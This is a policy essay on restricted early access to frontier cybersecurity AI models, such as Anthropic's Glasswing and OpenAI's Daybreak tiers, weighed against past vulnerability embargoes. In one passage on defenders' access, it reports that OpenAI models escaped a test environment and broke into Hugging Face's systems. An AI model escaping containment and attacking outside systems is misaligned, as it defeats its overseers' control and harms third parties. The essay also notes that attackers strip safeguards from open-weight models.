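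A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", according to an AFP report carried by The Standard. OpenAI wanted automated and more objective ways of checking users, so that small organisations could qualify too.

The contrast was smaller in practice. Only the highest tiers of the programme could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, starting with vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI still decided centrally who got its most permissive model, but many more people could get some form of extra access, and they could apply without being invited.

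By June the expanded programme was called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of another model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with tools meant to help defenders write patches as well as find flaws. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) divided access into two tiers:

- Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the system that screens security requests. OpenAI recommends it for most defenders.
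- Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work, for people who do advanced research or simulate attacks. GPT-5.6-Cyber was the newest at the time.

Both tiers accept individuals as well as organisations, while Anthropic admits individuals only to Defense Access. Applicants go through identity checks, sign legal attestations and accept monitoring. Since September, individual account holders have also needed a hardware security key. OpenAI also lets approved security companies build the models into their own services. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Akamai and Cloudflare among them. A small company that can pay one of these firms can benefit without applying.

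The two tiers differ greatly on the most sensitive tasks. In OpenAI's own test of requests such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2 per cent with Daybreak Blue and 1.5 per cent without it. Blue therefore gave vetted defenders almost no advantage over the public for this kind of work.

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model, to selected Daybreak Red customers. It was the first specialised security model that OpenAI rated "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were already using it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI planned to admit all approved Red customers over the following weeks. In the meantime it gave all of them access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, UA.News' *OpenAI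 releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports. OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with little money.

OpenAI's researchers reported using GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high in severity. They also reported developing working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla's rating gives the Firefox results some outside confirmation, but no independent party has verified the Linux results.

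Accounts of the fixes differ. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a CyberScoop report that the owners had patched everything. The other reports say that OpenAI sent Linux developers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, and that Mozilla had only begun to issue fixes. Their account is more plausible because maintainers have been slow to work through Anthropic's vulnerability reports.

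### Who was left out or admitted late

Anthropic's first public list of Project Glasswing participants was mostly large American technology companies. BT became the first British company to join publicly on 10 June, two months after the launch (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*). Others may have joined without saying so.

India had no members at first. Nasscom, the trade association for India's technology industry, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies should be included because they maintain code used around the world. This is a strong argument, since the companies that maintain code are able to fix it. Anthropic's June expansion included India, but Anthropic did not name the recipients. On 21 November Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, announced that it had access to Mythos 5.2. The Tech Portal's *India's Data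 Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that the company's statement did not say which tier it had joined.

Foreign companies may still be cautious about the top tier, since the US government helps review applicants. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this kind of work, but in October Anthropic was still deciding admissions itself.

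Some defenders had accounts but could not get the models to help them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. The most awkward case was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, whose systems were broken into in July by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the incident. He thought Daybreak Blue closed this gap, but it does so only for defenders who are approved before an attack begins or soon enough afterward to matter.

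Some other researchers consider Blue too restrictive and say it leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the safeguards from freely downloadable models, according to TechCrunch, as relayed by The Vanguard USA. OpenAI's figure of 2 per cent supports this complaint for tasks such as developing exploits. The complaint is less persuasive for reviewing code or responding to an attack, where a defender rarely needs to make the requests that Blue refuses.

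The programmer O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepted that restricting the model was practical but objected to who benefits. He argued that large companies that can afford the contracts get a head start, while the open-source projects they depend on get the vulnerability reports. His point about money is weaker now that both developers offer subsidies and individuals can apply. But volunteers who get free access still have to find time to use it and to read reports of what others have found with these models.

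Maintainers complain mostly about this work. Several told Anthropic that they had very little capacity left, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so that they could design patches. Others asked for findings before anyone had reviewed them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used data transfer tool, received five findings from Mythos. Garrity recounts that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. A small project that received 50 reports of the same quality would have to investigate 40 that were not vulnerabilities. OpenAI attaches a proposed patch to its Linux reports, which saves maintainers from writing one, but they still have to check that it works and breaks nothing else.

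## Does the precedent carry over to AI models?

Some supporters of early access programmes see them as coordinated disclosure applied to models. Four employees of Comcast, the American cable and internet company, make this comparison most plainly in a piece for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank. They recall that researchers once published flaws whenever they liked and vendors sometimes denied the flaws existed, until CERT/CC and similar bodies established common rules. They want common, public rules for models too, under the name "Responsible Advanced Access". The rules would settle who is eligible, what recipients must do in return, the order in which others get access, who coordinates, and what happens to anyone who misuses a model.

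Comcast has an interest here, since operators of communications networks are obvious candidates for early access. It was also left out of the embargoed disclosure of the DNS vulnerability in 2008. When it asked what the patch was for, its supplier told it to install the patch and wait until August for the reason.

Other supporters rely less on the comparison. In *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models* (2026), BSA, a software trade association, backs a voluntary phased rollout so that trusted defenders can find and patch flaws before a model's public release. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, liken restricted access to a quarantine, which gains time but does not cure the disease. They mention Spectre and Meltdown as a reason to help hardware makers early if capacity allows, because flawed chips can stay in use for decades.

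Critics tend to object either to embargoes or to restricting access to AI models. The security blogger Jericho, in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026), thinks embargoes no longer hold, which would make them a poor precedent. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* warns that banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable for as long as they wait for the best AI tools. Joshua Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, argues that restrictions hold back startups and independent researchers whose inventions help defenders.

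Set out in full, the argument from precedent needs five premises:

1. The recipients can turn early access into protection.
2. That protection reaches people outside the circle.
3. Attackers do not gain the same means in the meantime.
4. The privilege ends at a known point.
5. Those who choose the recipients do so on defensible grounds.

An embargo that meets these conditions seems justified, even though it temporarily withholds information from most people. If early access to a model meets them, it should be justified for the same reasons. The argument fails if the AI programmes don't meet the conditions, and it is weaker wherever the embargoes didn't, because those embargoes are poor precedents.

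### Turning access into protection

The 2008 DNS case supports the first premise. Most of the people told early about the flaw wrote DNS software, and they released their patches together 14 weeks after they met. In *DNS 2008 and the new (old) nature of critical infrastructure*, Kaminsky (2009) reports that he had expected half of the affected servers to be patched after a year, and that about two-thirds were patched in less than a year.

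Those vendors had to deal with one flaw and agreed on the remedy in one meeting. A model can give its users an extremely long list of flaws. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that only 33 organisations supplied the figures behind the Glasswing partners' total of 129,000 flaws, an average of about 3,900 each. If another company's product contains the same code, a flaw may need its own embargo, with its own recipients and date.

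Patching is far behind discovery. Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 patches for the roughly 135,000 flaws found by the partners and Anthropic, or about 7 per cent. The true share is probably higher, because many partners did not disclose how much they had fixed, but it would have to be several times higher to change that conclusion.

Ee and Kraprayoon think the head start from early access will be wasted unless somebody also decides which defenders need help first, builds tools they can use and sends people to install them. A hospital that adds a new model to its network needs staff who can supervise the model without disrupting patient care, and it competes with banks to hire them.

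Software companies are in a better position to patch quickly. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. The result supports the first premise for software companies, but it complicates the case for restricting models, because these customers were using Opus 4.7, which was already generally available. The flaws they patched may have been easier to find than the ones Mythos finds. Even so, owning the code seems to have mattered more than having the strongest model.

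### Protection for people outside

When Meltdown and Spectre became public, Amazon's and Google's customers were already largely protected. DigitalOcean, which rented out the same kind of shared machines, needed 104 days to finish protecting its customers. Early notice benefited people who happened to buy from an informed company.

Glasswing began in much the same way. The partners had asked for confidentiality agreements, which limited what they could tell others. In May Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings and good practice with other companies' security teams and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* noted that this did not settle the critics' main complaint, that the 40 to 50 organisations in the programme saw what Mythos could do before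 everyone else and outsiders depended on what those organisations passed on.

A hospital can benefit from the model without having access to it, which partly answers R Street's point about hospitals having to wait. If Microsoft uses Mythos to fix Windows, every hospital that installs the update is safer. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, Schneier and Lie (2026) consider it sensible to start with the largest vendors for this reason. Models work best on code that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and those vendors maintain it.

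This leaves a gap, according to the same article. A model used without special preparation finds fewer vulnerabilities in industrial control systems, medical device software and the programs that regional banks run, because they are unlike most of its training data. The first Glasswing group also included few of their makers. The June expansion helps by adding power, water and healthcare organisations, but a hospital's protection still depends on whether the maker of each device has access to the model and engineers to use it.

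### How long attackers stay behind

Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years before two teams found it within two weeks of each other. A second finder threatens the secrecy of one embargoed flaw. A second model similar in ability to a restricted one is a broader threat, because it endangers the head start on every unpatched flaw that both models can find.

Rival developers catch up quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos on cybersecurity benchmarks within weeks, according to *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Kraprayoon works. Attackers would still have to get past OpenAI's safeguards to misuse GPT-5.5. They might also steal a model or train a cheaper one on its answers (distillation).

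Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are the most serious case because their developers can't monitor users or recall copies. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that such models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks by 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

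The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each attempted five times, which range from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2, so the range describes only the best open-weight model.

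AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from few simulations. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. When a model stalls, it may lack hacking skill or may just be bad at long projects. AISI probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly because it made little effort to get their best performance.

The main limitation is that the comparison ends before Mythos Preview. AISI considered Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps it had seen, and it would not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them on the same schedule. If they did, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. GLM 5.3 has since built attacks on six releases of Firefox. This is consistent with a gap of that size but isn't enough to measure it.

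A four-month head start leaves little time for repairs. Vendors in the Zero Day Initiative's records typically take more than three months to fix a flaw, so fixing one found on the first day would take up most of the head start. A flaw found in the third month would probably still be unfixed when an equivalent model became available.

Attackers can also find flaws by studying the fixes that defenders publish. In spring 2026 Hyunwoo Kim privately reported Dirty Frag, a flaw in the Linux kernel. The fix appeared in the kernel's public source code before the embargo ended, with nothing to mark it as a security fix. Jericho recounts that the developer Brad Spengler posted a link to it without comment. Another researcher, who had no inside information, worked out the flaw from the change and published an exploit on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end. An early-access programme that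 leads to thousands of patches gives attackers thousands of changes to study in this way.

Jericho takes such cases as proof that embargoes are finished. He overstates the case, because he counts KRACK as a broken embargo even though Vanhoef had let OpenBSD patch early. Some maintainers have nonetheless reached a similar view about flaws found with AI. Stanley was tempted to stop embargoing these flaws and assume that others could find them easily. Replying to Stanley on oss-security in *Re*, Coopersmith (2026) thought the Linux kernel team and the developers of three DNS programs agreed. One of these programs is BIND, whose publisher helped organise the 2008 embargo.

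AI developers and research teams are shortening their deadlines for the same reason. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period before it publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The company has seen more rediscovery as models improve, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Google's Project Zero will also move to 30 days in January 2028. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* adds that Project Zero rejects setting deadlines by severity, because severity doesn't affect how likely an attacker is to find a flaw.

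Little has gone wrong so far, which is evidence on the other side. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 public vulnerability records to Anthropic and reported known attacks on only two. Attackers may have easier targets, or their attacks may have gone undetected. The third premise is reasonable for a few months after a model appears, but after that it becomes a guess about when somebody will release an equivalent one.

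### A privilege with no end date

A vulnerability embargo can have an end date because the flaw can be fixed, and anyone who installs the fix no longer needs the flaw kept secret. Kaminsky planned to explain the DNS flaw on 6 August 2008, and Intel's partners expected to publish on 9 January 2018. Both secrets came out early, but the dates meant that nobody could keep the advance knowledge to themselves indefinitely. No patch can remove a model's ability to find flaws in other people's software, so there is no date on which giving everyone access becomes safe.

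Anthropic originally tied general release to better safeguards. In June, it acknowledged that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough. By early October, the public could use Fable 5.1, with many security requests blocked, and verified organisations could use Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocked. This works more like a licence than an embargo. Approved organisations will probably get the less restricted version of the next model first again, so they could stay ahead of everyone else for years even if each head start is short.

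The Linux distributions' private mailing list is a closer precedent than any of the three embargoes. Its members also have a permanent advantage over outsiders, but each vulnerability they learn about must be disclosed within 14 days, and the conditions for joining are public. An AI developer can't promise that a capability will stop being dangerous by a certain date, but it could promise to review each restriction on a fixed date and publish its reasons for keeping it.

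A restricted model has one clear advantage over a secret, in that the developer can cut off a defender that turns out to be untrustworthy. It can log what each user does with the model, limit the requests the model answers and close accounts. Access to Fable 5 stopped within days of its launch, reportedly at the US government's insistence, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Intel could not have taken back what a customer knew about Meltdown, and although Matasano deleted its post about the DNS flaw within hours, copies had already spread.

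The developer can take back access to the model, but not what people have learned from it. An organisation that loses access still has its list of unpatched flaws, some of them in other companies' products. Revoking access could also cut off an honest foreign company in the middle of its repairs. So the fourth premise fails as stated, but there is less reason to want an end date when the developer can revoke access.

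### Who chooses, and on what grounds

CloudFlare heard about Heartbleed through a friend of one of its engineers, a week before OpenSSL published the flaw. The AI programmes have done better at explaining who gets early access. In June Anthropic described its new partners by how many people an attack on them could harm, a criterion that outsiders can at least dispute. By October both Anthropic and OpenAI had described who could apply for each tier.

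The Comcast employees would still not let individual developers decide who gets early access. No company knows all the technology that power grids and telephone networks depend on, so a developer choosing alone will leave gaps without noticing. Rejected organisations have to guess whether the reason was "risk, relevance, or relationships", while their competitors can advertise better security. OpenSSL worried about such advertising in 2014, when it barred recipients from using early notice in their marketing. An AI developer also has a conflict of interest, because the defenders it selects are its customers.

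A public process would still have to choose between incompatible aims. BSA wants the most powerful tools to go first to the most capable defenders. Ee and Kraprayoon accept that reasoning for cloud companies, which can protect many customers at once, but they would also give priority to water and energy suppliers, because failures there do the most harm. Many of those suppliers are not capable defenders. Saxe's startups would rank low on either basis, since they have few customers and don't supply water or energy.

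Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic warned big companies about Mythos* goes further, calling for a coalition that includes workers and watchdogs as well as industry. These groups don't meet the usual tests for inclusion in an embargo because they can't write a patch or protect a network, but they could check whether the restrictions are necessary.

Kaminsky had asked the world to trust him about the DNS flaw, and three outside researchers vouched for it. Other researchers then began announcing flaws without details, and reporters treated each announcement as another emergency. In *This was not what I had in mind*, Kaminsky (2008) objected that nobody should announce a flaw this way without peer review, because finders can't judge the severity of their own discoveries. A developer that withholds a model as too dangerous is asking for the same kind of trust. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview give some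 independent support for Anthropic's account of how capable the model was, but they don't show that the first 11 named partners were the right ones.

### A library flaw, step by step

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website. Suppose a cloud company in an early access programme finds a similar flaw in another open-source library. The company uses the library on its servers, and so does a small home alarm manufacturer that is not in any programme and does not know who maintains the library.

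The timetable below uses three real figures. Maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. Under Anthropic's new policy, which covers reports from January 2027, the company publishes full technical details 30 days after a patch and aims to bring in an outside coordinator if maintainers don't respond within 15 days. The policy covers only Anthropic's own reports, so the timetable assumes that the cloud company has copied it. The other figures are invented, including the six weeks that the alarm maker needs to build, test and release an update.

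| Day | What happens | Cloud company's customers | Alarm owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The cloud company finds and confirms the flaw | Exposed | Exposed |
| 2 | It changes its own servers | Protected | Exposed |
| 3 | It reports the flaw to the maintainers, with a draft patch | Protected | Exposed |
| 17 | The maintainers publish their patch | Protected | In more danger, because attackers can study the patch |
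| 47 | The cloud company publishes the full details | Protected | In more danger still |
| 59 | The alarm maker releases its update | Protected | Protected once they install it |

The cloud company's customers gain first, without having to do anything. They may not be in the programme, so the second premise holds for them. Users of Linux distributions gain next. If the maintainers warn the distributions' private list, updates can be ready on day 17.

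The alarm owners gain nothing for 59 days, and for the last 42 they are probably worse off than if nobody had found the flaw, because the patch is public and a capable model might turn it into an exploit in hours. The alarm maker learns of the flaw on day 17 at the earliest, when attackers do, and only if someone there is watching the library's announcements. Under Anthropic's older rule, the full details would have come out 45 days after the patch, on day 62, after the update was available. Under the shorter rule, they come out 12 days before the update.

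Now suppose the maintainers or a coordinator tell the alarm maker on day 3. The company can start work with the draft patch and, if the draft changes little, finish on day 45. Its customers are then exposed for 28 days after the patch becomes public instead of 42, and they get the update two days before the full details are published. But the library may be in hundreds of products, and each manufacturer told is another party that could leak the flaw. A coordinator might therefore tell only the manufacturers whose customers could be harmed most and warn the others that an important release is coming.

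Joining a programme might help the alarm maker less than this early notice. Since October it has been able to apply for Anthropic's lowest tier and scan its own software, where it might find the same flaw. But it would then need an engineer who could tell a real flaw from a false positive, whereas with early notice somebody else has already checked.

The whole sequence exposes the alarm owners to a short period of larger risk instead of a long period of small risk. That is a good exchange if an attacker would soon have found the flaw anyway, as AISI's estimate suggests, and if the alarm maker releases its update. If the maker has gone out of business, the owners are worse off.

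### Practices the episodes support

The best-supported practice is to include downstream maintainers while the fix is still being written. In June 2014 Red Hat and Canonical found faults in OpenSSL's patch within hours of seeing it. In 2018 FreeBSD heard late about Meltdown and needed ten weeks after publication to issue its advisory. For AI, this means sharing draft patches and people's time, which is different from sending more reports. VulnCheck found that the curl project had decided 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner were not vulnerabilities. The researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted by ITPro, expects maintainers under this pressure to "burn out and give up". Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* promises human-reviewed reports at a pace maintainers can absorb, but neither that review nor the new deadlines apply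 to the scanner's reports.

The precedent gives nearly as much support to preparing for an early end, since all three secrets came out ahead of schedule. Preparation helped in January 2018. Microsoft had already warned Azure customers of a compulsory maintenance period, and patches existed for most high-risk systems on the day of disclosure, according to an expert quoted in TechTarget's *Huge coordinated vulnerability disclosure needed for Meltdown*. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security consultancy Luta Security, similarly says that the teams that coped best with the Log4j flaw had practised beforehand. For a restricted model, the early end would be the release of an equivalent open-weight model, and defenders would not control the timing. To prepare, programme members could rank their unpatched flaws now and write workarounds for the worst of them.

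The evidence for a neutral coordinator is moderate. CERT/CC contacted about 150 vendors about the DNS flaw in 2008, while in 2017 nobody was responsible for finding overlooked vendors, and the smaller clouds and US-CERT were caught unprepared. But these are only two cases, and the DNS flaw was much simpler. It is also unclear who would be the coordinator for AI-discovered flaws. According to Luta Security's *Insights*, the White House has launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate scanning, check findings and set priorities for repairs. It might have the necessary authority, but foreign vendors may doubt that a US government body is neutral, for the same reasons companies were wary of warning US agencies about Heartbleed.

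Publishing the selection criteria has the weakest support as a security measure. OpenSSL wrote down its rules after the quarrels over Heartbleed and later judged that they worked well, but nobody has shown that published rules lead to faster patching or fewer leaks. The argument for publishing them is fairness, since an organisation that can read the rules can apply or object to a specific rule. Publishing them also takes little effort and reveals nothing about any flaw.

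There is good support for measuring patching outside the circle, because nearly everything known about how the DNS and Heartbleed disclosures worked comes from people who counted unpatched machines. The Heartbleed team's randomised experiment also showed that telling operators which of their machines are vulnerable speeds up repairs. AI developers mainly publish how many flaws they have found, while outsiders provide somewhat better data on fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of 217 findings marked as fixed after seven months, but that figure counts patches that maintainers have written, which people may not install for months. For the alarm maker's customers, the useful figure would be the share of alarms still running the old library on day 59, and again a month later.
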